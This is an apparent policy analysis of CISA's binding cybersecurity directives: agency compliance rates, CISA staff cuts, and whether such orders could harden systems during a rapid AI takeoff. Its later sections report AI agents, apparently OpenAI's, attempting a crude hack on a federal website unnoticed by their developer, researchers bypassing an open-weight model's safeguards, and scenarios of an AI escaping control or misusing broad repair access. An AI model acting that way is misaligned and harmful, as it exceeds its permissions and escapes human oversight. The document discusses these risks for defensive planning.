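The figures for BOD 18-02 come from DHS's assessments of the government's most important systems. GAO reported that assessors had found 196 serious weaknesses by the end of September 2019 and that agencies had fixed 36 of them (18 percent) within 30 days. DHS put the on-time share at about 30 percent. Some of the 196 may not yet have reached their deadline, in which case the 18 percent figure would understate how often agencies met it.

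### The kind of work

BOD 16-02 is the best evidence that replacing hardware is slower than fixing software, because it required both. Agencies took about six months to fix the half of the devices that they could patch or upgrade, and another 19 months to replace the rest.

Software work can be slow too, as it was under the cloud and email directives. Agencies could meet BOD 25-01 by changing settings, yet most missed the deadline. Setting DMARC to "reject" is just as simple, but agencies did it far less often for domains that sent email, where it could block legitimate messages. The risk of disruption therefore probably mattered more than the number of steps. That would also explain why agencies switched off SolarWinds Orion so readily.

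BOD 18-02 required some of the hardest work. DHS told GAO that problems such as poorly separated networks needed long-term planning, purchases and testing. One agency expected to need more than a year to redesign its network.

Urgency alone does not seem to explain how fast agencies complied. Attackers were active when CISA issued the SolarWinds and Exchange orders, but DHS also issued BOD 16-02 in response to specific hacking tools, and compliance took 25 months. Low urgency may have slowed BOD 18-01. FCW reported in 2019 that DHS was happy to accept large gains on email and web security and bring the stragglers into line after the deadline.

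### Outside scans and suppliers

Agencies fixed flaws that DHS could see from the internet much faster than they secured firewalls it couldn't see. At the Interior Department, websites listed on a public dashboard complied far more often than unlisted ones. But flaws that DHS can see are also easier for attackers to find, so a sensible agency would fix them first even if nobody were checking.

Nearly all agencies fell short of full compliance with BOD 18-01, even though DHS could see their progress through scans. Compliance with the SolarWinds order did not require that visibility, as the order relied on agencies' own reports.

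Suppliers can prevent an agency from finishing required work, as happened to more than 50 agencies with the 3DES cipher. Log4j repairs often had to wait for suppliers' updates. Supplier problems can also hide failures. In a review of how agencies oversee cloud contractors, GAO warned that some agencies might not promptly detect attempts at unauthorized access.

Supplier delays don't explain slow compliance with BOD 25-01, because Microsoft already offered the required settings. They also don't explain most late repairs under BOD 15-01 if patches for those flaws were generally available.

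### Knowing what one owns

An agency can't fix a system it doesn't know it has. This problem appeared under several directives. Forty of 102 agencies missed the deadline for listing their cloud tenants, and staff in one Interior Department office didn't know which machines were theirs.

A good inventory does not help much if nobody is responsible for the repair. Experts told Edwards that security teams usually find the flaws but depend on separate IT teams to patch them. BOD 16-02 may be a case where good information did not bring fast results. Agencies could count their remaining firewalls and routers well enough to report progress, but still took two years to replace them.

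Poor inventories also inflate compliance scores. The CDM dashboards should help, but their data are not yet reliable. GAO recommended that CISA fix the program's data quality problems and issue more guidance on using the program. The recommendation on guidance for network security and data protection was still open in May 2026.

### Size

A perfect score is harder for large organizations to achieve. Edwards found that organizations with at least 50,000 employees had an 85 percent chance of having a detectable flaw from the KEV catalog, more than twice the overall rate. Edwards thought large organizations still fixed these flaws faster because they probably had better inventories and clearer plans.

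Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* cites research which found that organizations of any size can fix only about 10 percent of their open flaws a month. Both findings could be true, because a large organization may fix the few flaws in the catalog first and clear the rest of its backlog no faster than a small one.

Size doesn't explain the differences within Interior. The National Park Service had more devices than any other bureau in the inspector general's comparison, but far fewer long-overdue flaws than the Bureau of Land Management.

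### Money and staff

All 12 agencies in GAO's sample spent more than $30 million on cybersecurity in fiscal 2017, so comparing them with other agencies gives a rough test of whether money helps. The comparison below excludes the sample from the government-wide totals where possible.

| Result | The 12 sampled agencies | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws fixed in 30 days, 2016–17 | About 90% | 87% (all agencies) |
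| Serious weaknesses in key systems fixed in 30 days | 22 of 86 (26%) | 14 of 110 (13%) (other agencies) |
| The same weaknesses still open in October 2019 | 32 of 86 (37%) | 43 of 110 (39%) (other agencies) |
| Every BOD 18-01 rule met, May 2019 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 3 of 71 (4%) (other agencies) |

The last row is valid only if all 12 were among the 83 agencies in GAO's analysis. If they were, a gap that large in the sample's favor would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time.

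Bigger budgets seem to have made little difference to routine patching and did not noticeably reduce the share of serious weaknesses that stayed open, but they may have helped with complicated work. These comparisons probably understate the effect of money, because some of the agencies outside the sample also spent more than $30 million. But the sampled agencies may have had better managers, or weaknesses that were easier to fix.

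Money was more likely to have been an obstacle under BOD 16-02, which required new equipment, than under BOD 25-01. Agencies can lack skilled staff even when equipment is cheap, and in 2019 DHS suggested that OMB check whether agencies were using their budgets to train or hire specialists.

DHS fell behind on assessments under BOD 18-02 partly because it had too few staff. By March 2021, it had hired more staff and combined several assessments into one, and officials told GAO they expected to assess the most critical systems every three years. Because DHS made both changes, it isn't clear how much the extra staff helped.

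### Did the directives cause the improvement?

DHS told Congress that agencies had patched faster under BOD 15-01 partly because the directive set clear expectations and timelines. That is plausible, but GAO had no earlier figures for comparison.

Regular scan results might have led agencies to fix more flaws even without the deadline in BOD 15-01. In October 2014, seven months before that directive, OMB had told DHS to scan agencies' public-facing systems regularly. If DHS kept the data from those months, it could compare repair times before and after the directive.

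The evidence is stronger for DMARC because agencies can be compared with large companies. eWeek's *US Gov’t Outpacing Enterprises in Adopting DMARC Email Security Policy* (2018) reported figures from Agari for July 2018, nine months after BOD 18-01.

| Agari's figures, July 2018 | Federal domains | Fortune 500 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Any DMARC policy | 81% | About one-third |
| "Reject" | 52% | 5% |

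The federal share with "reject" rose by 37 percentage points in six months, from 15 percent in January. The Fortune 500 share can't have risen by more than 5 points, even if no company used "reject" at the start of the year. If those companies are a fair comparison, a general trend explains little of the federal increase.

Large companies are an imperfect comparison for federal agencies. Many federal domains sent no email and were easy to protect, while a large company's main domain nearly always sends some. But halving the federal figure to allow for this would still leave it about five times the companies' rate. Agari had a commercial reason to make companies look behind, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the federal figure. BOD 18-01 probably caused most of the rise. The public scorecards and vendors' offers of help that followed the order may also have contributed, and a study of DMARC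 alone could not separate their effects from the deadline's.

For the KEV catalog, state and local governments are a closer comparison. In CISA's 2023 results, the share of listed flaws exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 percent at federal agencies and by 31 percent in a combined group of these governments and critical infrastructure operators. If the federal share would also have fallen by 31 percent without the binding order, it would have ended at 69 percent of its starting level instead of 28, so the order lowered federal exposure by about 59 percent.

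The assumption may be wrong, because the other group had volunteered for CISA's scans and federal agencies may have started with more repairs that were easy. Edwards's data suggest that state and local governments were slower, but Edwards gave no separate deadline figure for them.

Neither comparison measures the catalog's full effect, because anyone can use it. Bitsight's researchers found that it helped companies and local governments choose which flaws to fix, according to The Record. The difference between federal agencies and everyone else is therefore better evidence about the effect of the compulsory deadlines than about the effect of the catalog.

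Publicity and the danger of a flaw also affect how fast it gets fixed. Edwards found that organizations fixed listed flaws linked to ransomware about 2.5 times as fast as other listed flaws. Most of these organizations had no legal deadline, so fear of an attack may have been enough to speed them up. The mix of flaws can also change from year to year. Agencies will score better in a year with more flaws that automatic updates can fix, even if they work no harder.

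A researcher could use BOD 15-01 to separate the effect of a deadline from these other causes. Its deadline applied to flaws with a severity score of 10.0 but not 9.3, so the researcher could compare how quickly the same agencies fixed each kind. If DHS's scans had already found both kinds before May 2015, and agencies fixed only the 10.0 flaws faster afterward, the deadline would be the likely reason. BOD 19-02 then gave high-severity flaws a deadline too, so the researcher could check whether the gap closed.

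Such a study would have to count flaws that were still open and track flaws that had no deadline. If Tenable's figure of 10 percent a month reflects a real limit on staff time, agencies may have met one deadline by postponing other repairs. That could still be worthwhile, since attackers never use most flaws, but the gain would be smaller than the compliance rate suggests.

### CISA's capacity in 2025 and 2026

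CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025, 2,540 that May and 2,389 by March 2026, according to MeriTalk. That is a fall of 28 percent in 14 months. *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* (Geller, 2025) put the loss at roughly 1,000 people by June 2025, more than the 760 implied by the May headcount. The higher figure may include people who had stopped working but were still on the payroll. *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (Federal News Network, 2025) reported that more than a dozen senior leaders were among those who left.

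Several departures affected the work behind the directives. ExecutiveGov reported that Shelly Hartsook, who oversaw the CDM program, was leaving. MeriTalk reported the departure of Sandy Radesky, the associate director for vulnerability management. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who had helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, was leaving too. That report came out on October 23, 2026, about six weeks before agencies had to comply fully with BOD 26-04.

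Two shutdowns reduced capacity further. The whole government lost funding for 43 days in October and November 2025, and DHS lost it again in February 2026. Before the second shutdown, Gottumukkala told Congress that CISA planned to keep 888 of its 2,341 employees at work (Gottumukkala, *Oversight Hearing*, 2026). Nick Andersen, who succeeded Gottumukkala as acting director, testified that the round-the-clock operations center stayed open, but that security assessments were late and work on binding directives could be delayed (McNeill, *Funding Lapse and Security Gaps*, 2026).

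Andersen also said that CISA had 1,000 vacancies and that six members of a threat-hunting team had resigned in one day, according to The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations*. At the hearing, he listed delays in issuing directives among the shutdown's harms but did not name any that had been delayed.

One measure of CISA's output, the rate at which it added flaws to the KEV catalog, rose during the DHS shutdown. The acting directors told Congress that CISA had added 257 flaws under the Trump administration by February 11, 2026, and 292 by March 25. That is 5.8 a week over a period that fell almost entirely within the shutdown, compared with about 4.6 a week before. These additions suggest that the catalog kept running with most of the staff at home. The increase doesn't mean that CISA became more efficient, because the pace depends partly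 on what attackers do.

CISA has published no figures on how the staff losses or shutdowns affected scanning or agencies' repairs. Automated scans need few people, so the damage is more likely in manual work, such as assessing important systems and pressing agencies about overdue repairs. In August 2026, the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) published a request for GAO to study the staff losses. According to the request, "little is known" about their effect on CISA's programs. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) had already released a letter asking CISA for staffing data.

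The two shutdowns could help show whether the speed of repairs depends more on CISA's staff or on the agencies' staff. The one in autumn 2025 affected both CISA and the agencies that make repairs, while the later one affected only DHS, which includes CISA. If repairs slowed in both, CISA's staff probably matter a great deal. If they slowed only in the autumn, the agencies' staff matter more. The answer should be in CISA's monthly scan data.

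CISA has begun to rebuild. In September 2026, it had about 250 prospective hires awaiting security clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reported that it was close to filling hundreds of posts. Even if all 250 joined and nobody else left, CISA would have about 660 fewer people than in January 2025. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 900 more positions.

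CISA's influence may depend on its leaders as well as its headcount. *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) quotes an industry source who said the agency was "at the table, not in the game". CISA still issued a major order, BOD 26-04, about two weeks later.

### "Often effective" and the harsher audits

GAO concluded in 2020 that directives had "often been effective" in strengthening federal cybersecurity, although agencies had missed deadlines under four of the five directives it reviewed. Later audits of the IRS, Interior and the cloud directive found thousands of overdue flaws and dozens of noncompliant agencies. These findings are mostly compatible, because GAO gave weight to improvement over time, while the later auditors mainly looked at what remained undone.

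The sources disagree more seriously about how far to trust agencies' own reports. GAO counted the firewalls and routers secured under BOD 16-02 among the reported improvements, although DHS had not checked them. Inspectors general have since found unreliable figures at the IRS and within DHS. GAO's favorable conclusion is therefore well supported for flaws that DHS could scan for, but much less so for equipment inside agencies' networks.

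GAO and the DHS inspector general proposed different solutions. All four of GAO's 2020 recommendations concerned how DHS ran the process, and DHS had carried them out by April 2021. In a review of BOD 25-01, the inspector general instead blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its orders.

Yet these two diagnoses rest on similar numbers. On the strictest test, 7 percent of agencies passed under BOD 18-01 and 14 percent under BOD 25-01. GAO could be more positive because it also knew that agencies had met each requirement on most of their domains. If a similar count showed that agencies had most of the cloud settings in place, the case for stronger powers would be much weaker than it appears from the 86 percent failure rate.

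## Could directives harden systems during an AI takeoff?

If a takeoff left defenders several months, agencies could probably fix most of the known flaws in their systems, judging by their best year under BOD 15-01. If it left only days, CISA could do little more than order agencies to disconnect systems. Even perfect compliance would not protect the AI companies' own computers, where a takeoff would probably start, or stop an attacker that could find new flaws faster than defenders could fix them.

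### How long a takeoff might last

In an AI takeoff, AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, usually because AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in *Superintelligence* (2014). A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He argued that in a fast takeoff people would have to rely on preparations they had already made. In a moderate one, they could use existing institutions and security protocols but would have no time to develop new ones. Directives, which Congress created a few months after the book came out, would now count as an existing institution.

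Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used "slow" very differently in the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years is about 19 percent growth a year, so this "slow" takeoff would be hard to miss and would fit Bostrom's moderate category. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

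In 2025, Davidson and Houlden of the research group Forethought estimated how far AI could improve through better software alone, without more computer chips. They thought an explosion in AI progress driven by software would be about 60 percent likely to compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent likely to compress more than ten years into the same time.

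The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models takeoff in stages. The first is an "automated coder" that could replace a company's programming staff. Next is a superhuman AI researcher that makes the human researchers obsolete. The last is superintelligence, which the group defines as AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

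In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland estimated a 30 percent chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 percent chance in under three years. The model alone gave 26 and 43 percent. Lifland raised both figures partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design and manufacturing.

The model's result depends heavily on whether AI gets better at choosing experiments faster than good research ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of ability can take less time than the last, and going from superhuman researcher to superintelligence may take only months. Otherwise, the acceleration can stall until more computing power arrives. Many of the model's inputs are guesses, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, trusted its forecast of how fast takeoff would be less than its forecast of when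 takeoff would happen.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, their group's scenario of a takeoff during 2027. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent, which implies an earlier takeoff.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

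### The time defenders would have

The takeoff window is the time between the first recognized sign of rapid AI self-improvement and the point after which new defenses would come too late. It could be much shorter than the takeoff if people dismissed the early signs, or if AI learned to break into most systems long before it became superintelligent. It could be longer if defenders acted on weak evidence. If METR's estimate counts as the first sign, the window opened in November 2026.

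Nobody can measure the window in advance, but one current proposal suggests practical lengths. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports a recommended wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen.

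Such a wait would apply to each major step, so defenders would get several waits in a takeoff with several steps. The wait would be most useful if defenders could use the new model while its developer could not use it to build a successor. Anthropic's own rule allows this for safety and security work, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post on the plan. Extending that access to federal agencies seems a natural step, but the rule does not include it.

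The other practical window is the time it takes for dangerous abilities to spread. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months. Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the leading open-weight model on Epoch's index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

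Anthropic's experience suggests a slightly shorter lag. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks without human help, and released it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) judged that GLM-5.3 was similarly capable. The researchers got around its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of attempts, using simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI, but Epoch's index independently puts the lag in the same range.

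Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has called this kind of lag an "adaptation buffer". In a 2025 essay, she argued that using the delay to prepare for a dangerous ability is more promising than trying to keep it from spreading. The buffer protects only against people who have to wait for the open-weight version. It doesn't protect against the leading model itself if that model gets out of control, and a thief who copied the model could end the delay overnight.

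### An example with 100 flaws

Agencies' past repair times give a rough idea of what they could finish in such windows. In 2016–17, the best year under BOD 15-01, the median repair took 6 days and agencies fixed 87 percent of critical flaws within 30. A Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the time until something fails, can match both numbers:

share fixed by day t = 1 − exp(−(t / 10.4)^0.67)

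The scale is 10.4 days and the shape is 0.67. Because the shape is below 1, repairs slow down as flaws age. Agencies are closing open flaws at a rate of about 14 percent a day one day after detection, but only about 3 percent a day by day 90.

The table applies the curve to 100 flaws, about as many as DHS's scanners found in six weeks under BOD 15-01. The chance that agencies have closed all 100 is the share fixed raised to the 100th power. The last two columns use the model that splits flaws into easy and hard groups, which also matches that year's mean repair time.

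| Time since detection | Share fixed (Weibull) | Chance all 100 are fixed (Weibull) | Share fixed (two groups) | Chance all 100 are fixed (two groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 19% | Under 0.1% | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| 3 days | 35% | Under 0.1% | 31% | Under 0.1% |
| 14 days | 71% | Under 0.1% | 75% | Under 0.1% |
| 60 days | 96% | 2% | 92% | Under 0.1% |
| 90 days | 98.6% | 24% | 95% | Under 1% |
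| 180 days | 99.9% | 89% | 98.7% | 26% |

Under either model, agencies would have fixed nearly everything after 90 days but would probably still have at least one flaw open. The models give different probabilities of an open flaw because the data contain little information about the slowest repairs. The Weibull curve is likely too optimistic about those repairs, since it implies a mean of about 14 days and the measured mean was 18.

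Several assumptions matter:

- The clock starts when a scan detects the flaw. Suppose CISA took five days to list a flaw, as it did with the PHP flaws in October 2026, and scans needed two more weeks to find it. A 90-day window would then leave 71 days for repairs, and the Weibull chance of closing all 100 would fall from 24 percent to 7.
- Every flaw has a patch or some other remedy on the day of detection.
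- Repairs are independent. In practice one neglected network may account for many late repairs, which makes a perfect result more likely but leaves more flaws open when agencies fall short.
- Agencies work as fast as they did in 2016–17. An emergency might make them faster, and a flood of new flaws might make them slower.
- No new flaws appear during the window.

By the same curve, agencies would have to make every repair 2.4 times as fast, with a median of two and a half days, to have a 95 percent chance of closing all 100 flaws in 90 days. That seems achievable for ordinary software. For the same chance of finishing in 14 days, they would need a median of under 10 hours. To finish in three days, they would need a median of about two hours, which is less time than most agencies would take just to agree on an outage for an important system.

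### What an order could do in days

CISA already has the legal power to issue directives, and it has issued an emergency directive the same day Microsoft released patches. A government that waited for a takeoff before asking Congress for this power would probably use up much of the time available to harden systems.

The law lets CISA issue an emergency directive only in response to a substantial threat to an agency's information security, and it is not entirely clear what would qualify. News that AI research had doubled in speed might not, since it concerns a company's productivity rather than an attack. Evidence that a new model could break into common government software probably would. No court appears to have ruled on anything similar, so this reading is an inference.

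Disconnecting a system is the fastest way to protect it, because agencies don't have to wait for a patch. It also works against flaws that nobody has discovered. The SolarWinds order is the best precedent, but a takeoff might call for disconnecting systems that agencies need far more, such as those that pay benefits or control air traffic. CISA could reduce the disruption by deciding in advance which systems agencies can go without and for how long, and by rehearsing the order.

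Settings that agencies put in place beforehand can help even in a takeoff that lasts hours. A server that has dropped an old encryption method, or a cloud account that requires multifactor authentication, needs no further action during the takeoff. This fits Bostrom's point about fast takeoffs, and it makes slow directives more valuable than they look. BOD 18-01 took effect slowly, but a domain that adopted a DMARC policy of "reject" in 2018 has probably been harder to impersonate ever since.

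But agencies are well behind on this kind of preparation. In February 2026, 78 of 102 still lacked some of the mandatory cloud settings. The schedule for replacing unsupported firewalls and routers runs to February 2028, and the AI Futures forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If both hold, some of the old equipment will still be running when AI takes over AI research. Shortening the schedule would help only if manufacturers could deliver replacements sooner and agencies could pay for them.

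### One open system

An intruder may need only one way in, so a 98.6 percent repair rate can sound much safer than it is. How much safer agencies would be depends on the attacker.

Suppose a criminal group has working attacks for 5 of the 100 flaws, chosen at random. On day 30, with 13 percent of flaws open, the group has about a 50 percent chance that at least one of its attacks works. By day 90 the chance falls to about 7 percent. But an attacker that can exploit any of the 100 flaws needs only one to be open, and on the Weibull curve it still has a 76 percent chance of success on day 90.

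A superhuman AI would presumably be more like the second attacker. Criminals using downloadable models fall between the two, and become more like the second as the models improve. Directives are therefore better suited to the months in which dangerous abilities spread than to defending against the most capable AI in the world.

Even after getting into one system, an attacker does not control the government and still has to move to other machines, avoid notice and do something harmful. Agencies can make each step harder by separating their networks, limiting what each account can do and keeping records of activity. These defenses would be among the most useful in a takeoff, but judging by BOD 18-02, agencies would be unlikely to finish putting them in place during one.

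Bernardi and colleagues made a broader version of this argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They divided defenses into those that make a harmful use of AI less likely, those that stop the use from causing harm, and those that limit the damage afterward. Their paper is about society in general, so applying it to directives is an inference, but it suggests a gap. The main directives require agencies to prevent break-ins and include much less about running a benefits office for a month without its computers. Offline backups and practiced manual procedures would still help if every technical barrier failed.

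### Flaws that nobody has listed

The repair model covers flaws that scanners can recognize. Defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which suggests how many flaws scanners can't recognize. A capable enough attacker could have found those vulnerabilities first. A directive can't set a repair deadline for a flaw that no defender knows about.

Known flaws can be dangerous before agencies have an update to install. Developers of open-source software often publish the corrected code before they ship the update, and anyone can study it in the meantime. Lee (2026) tested this with Firefox in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim.

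An agency that installed each Firefox update within a minute would still have been exposed during that gap. Only the developer can close it, by shipping updates sooner or publishing the code later. The agency could have blocked risky websites or run the browser in an isolated environment, and a directive could require either. Lee's result therefore supports orders that limit what a compromised program can reach.

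Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws first, as they did with Mythos Preview, and five months is a useful lead. But each flaw still needs a fix to be written, shipped and installed, and the people who do that work are already under pressure. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures that people called "Black October", which included the PHP flaws and others in GitLab, a platform for storing and building software. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that emergency responders were strained. Lambert read the strain as a sign that the system was working, since it meant more people and money were going into repairs.

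Lambert may be right about the long run. Attackers can't use a flaw once defenders have fixed it, and any one program presumably has a finite number of flaws. In the short run, though, a wave of disclosures gives defenders more work to do in the same number of weeks.

### Letting AI make the repairs

AI may be the only way to cut median repair times to hours. Anthropic is the best current example. According to The Straits Times, it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved staff to security, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Parekh adds that Anthropic's own models found many of the issues.

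A federal department would struggle to match this. Anthropic has a single management team, modern software and some of the world's best AI engineers, and it could stop other work to free up staff. The total also doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remained. It is good evidence that AI can find large numbers of flaws, but weaker evidence that it can repair a 20-year-old payroll system without breaking it.

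AI would also speed up some repairs much more than others. It can write a patch or test a setting quickly, but it can't deliver a firewall or make a supplier change its product. If AI instantly fixed the 82 easy flaws in the two-group model, but the 18 hard ones were still repaired at the old pace, the chance of closing all 100 in 90 days would still be under 1 percent. The typical repair would be much faster, but the flaws that stay open longest would take as long to fix as before.

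A more serious worry is that an AI able to repair every federal system would need access to every federal system. Such access made Kaspersky's antivirus software a concern and the SolarWinds updates so damaging. If the AI were misaligned, or if an attacker took control of it, a directive to install it everywhere would already have given the AI or the attacker that access. The risk would be greatest during a takeoff, when the newest models would be the most useful for repairs and the least understood.

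Agencies could limit the danger in several ways. They could use an older, well-understood model, let it propose changes but not make them, or give it access to one network at a time. They could also have a different company's model check its work. Each precaution would slow the work or limit what the AI can do. If a person has to approve every change, changes must wait for that person's working hours, and agencies could not achieve a two-hour median. A reasonable compromise would be to let AI install routine updates from known suppliers automatically and keep human approval for changes to login systems, firewalls and monitoring tools.

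Ordinary automation can also do part of the job without these risks. If an agency extended the automatic updates used on laptops and browsers to more of its servers before a takeoff, it would have less need for an AI with broad powers during one.

### OpenAI's agents on government websites

AI agents have already reached federal systems that directives cover. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways. They had accessed public information on two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and data from the Census Bureau. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, that OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to private information and no changes to the SEC's systems.

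Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported a more worrying case on the same day. Agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had attempted a rudimentary hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no sign of an effect on its website or databases. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce Departments and at state websites in California, Maryland, Illinois, Texas and New York, though it could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

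These incidents are evidence that government systems are exposed to AI agents. An agent that can open a public government page can also try a known attack on the server behind it, and at least one apparently did. But most of the confirmed activity was reading public pages, and the one reported hacking attempt was crude and failed, so the incidents are not evidence that AI can take over government systems.

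The delay in learning about the incidents may matter more than the damage they did. OpenAI did not know about them as they happened, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, conceded that it had not disclosed such incidents as quickly as it would have liked. CISA can't issue an emergency directive about activity it doesn't know about. If a future model did something similar with more skill, part of the takeoff window could pass before anyone outside the company, or even inside it, knew it had begun.

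A directive could require agencies to record traffic from AI agents, keep the records for a set period and report suspicious behavior to CISA within hours. The records would be incomplete because agents don't always identify themselves, but they would still give CISA a source of warning that doesn't depend on the agents' developers.

### Systems outside the orders

Directives bind only federal civilian agencies, so they don't cover the state websites in Transluce's report. They also wouldn't cover most of the computers that would matter in a takeoff.

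The AI companies' own systems would need hardening first, because an AI that escaped its developer's control would start on the developer's machines, and a thief who wanted a powerful model would look for it there. CISA's rules for contractors might cover an AI company's chatbot service for federal employees, but CISA can't tell the company how to protect the computers it uses to train its models. It also can't tell commercial data centers, where escaped or stolen models would probably run, how to protect theirs.

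The directives also don't cover most power companies, with exceptions such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility. The main US grid has mandatory security standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. One gives utilities up to 35 days to evaluate a patch for important control systems, then another 35 to install it or plan another way to reduce the risk. A utility could follow that rule and still spend most of a 90-day window on a single patch. Rushing is also risky, because a bad update to a control system could cause the blackout it was meant to prevent.

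The military and intelligence agencies are exempt from CISA's directives, but a January 2022 presidential memorandum gave the National Security Agency the power to issue binding directives for national security systems. Outsiders can't easily judge how quickly those agencies comply, because results for classified networks are mostly secret.

Federal hardening still has value despite these gaps. Civilian agencies hold tax and personnel records, run scientific supercomputers and pay benefits that millions of people live on. They would also have to lead the response to an emergency, which they could hardly do with compromised email. But directives alone would protect almost none of the places where a takeoff is likely to start, even though they would protect some of its likely victims.

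### Orders to private operators

Congress could extend the power to private companies, and the government's directives to pipeline operators are a precedent. In May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the country's largest fuel pipeline for several days. Three weeks later, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), another part of DHS, issued a security directive requiring operators of critical pipelines to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents to CISA within 12 hours, and review their defenses within 30 days. TSA ordered specific technical protections in July.

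TSA could move that fast because Congress had already let it issue security directives without the usual public comment period. Unlike CISA, it can also fine those who disobey. But moving that fast caused problems. Pipeline companies complained that the July order was too rigid for equipment that can't simply restart for an update, and a year later TSA replaced many of the order's fixed measures with goals that each company could meet in its own way.

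Applying the model to AI companies is an inference, but it has some appeal. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so an order would cover far fewer organizations than the 102 agencies under BOD 25-01. These companies also have more money and skilled staff than most agencies, and the 18,000 fixes suggest a company can move quickly once its leaders decide to.

The government has already used another way to give an AI laboratory an urgent order. In 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security concerns without defining them. The order limited who could use the models and did not address the security of the company's computers. It shows that the government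 can give an AI laboratory an order at short notice, and that an order without clear reasons can lead to a public dispute.

CISA would be an awkward choice to supervise the laboratories. It has lost more than a quarter of its staff since January 2025, and its experience is in checking common products for known flaws. A laboratory's most important protections, such as limits on who can copy a model, are often unique to it. A rule general enough to cover every laboratory might be too vague to enforce, and a detailed one could soon be out of date. If CISA scanned the laboratories from inside, its own systems would also become a target for anyone who wanted to steal a model.

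*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) instead proposes principles for a new law, including outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on the pace of development. According to Parekh's summary, the law would block companies from training or deploying models above certain thresholds unless their safety and security had kept up.

Amodei's rule would reverse the incentive in a directive. An agency that misses CISA's deadline can keep operating with the flaw unfixed, so it loses little by delaying. A laboratory under the rule could not proceed to its next model until it had finished the security work, and it would lose some of its lead over competitors with every week of delay. The rule would depend on inspectors who could tell whether a laboratory was secure or had only documented that it was, and on companies in other countries accepting something similar. It would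 also do nothing to harden power companies, hospitals or cities, which don't build models.
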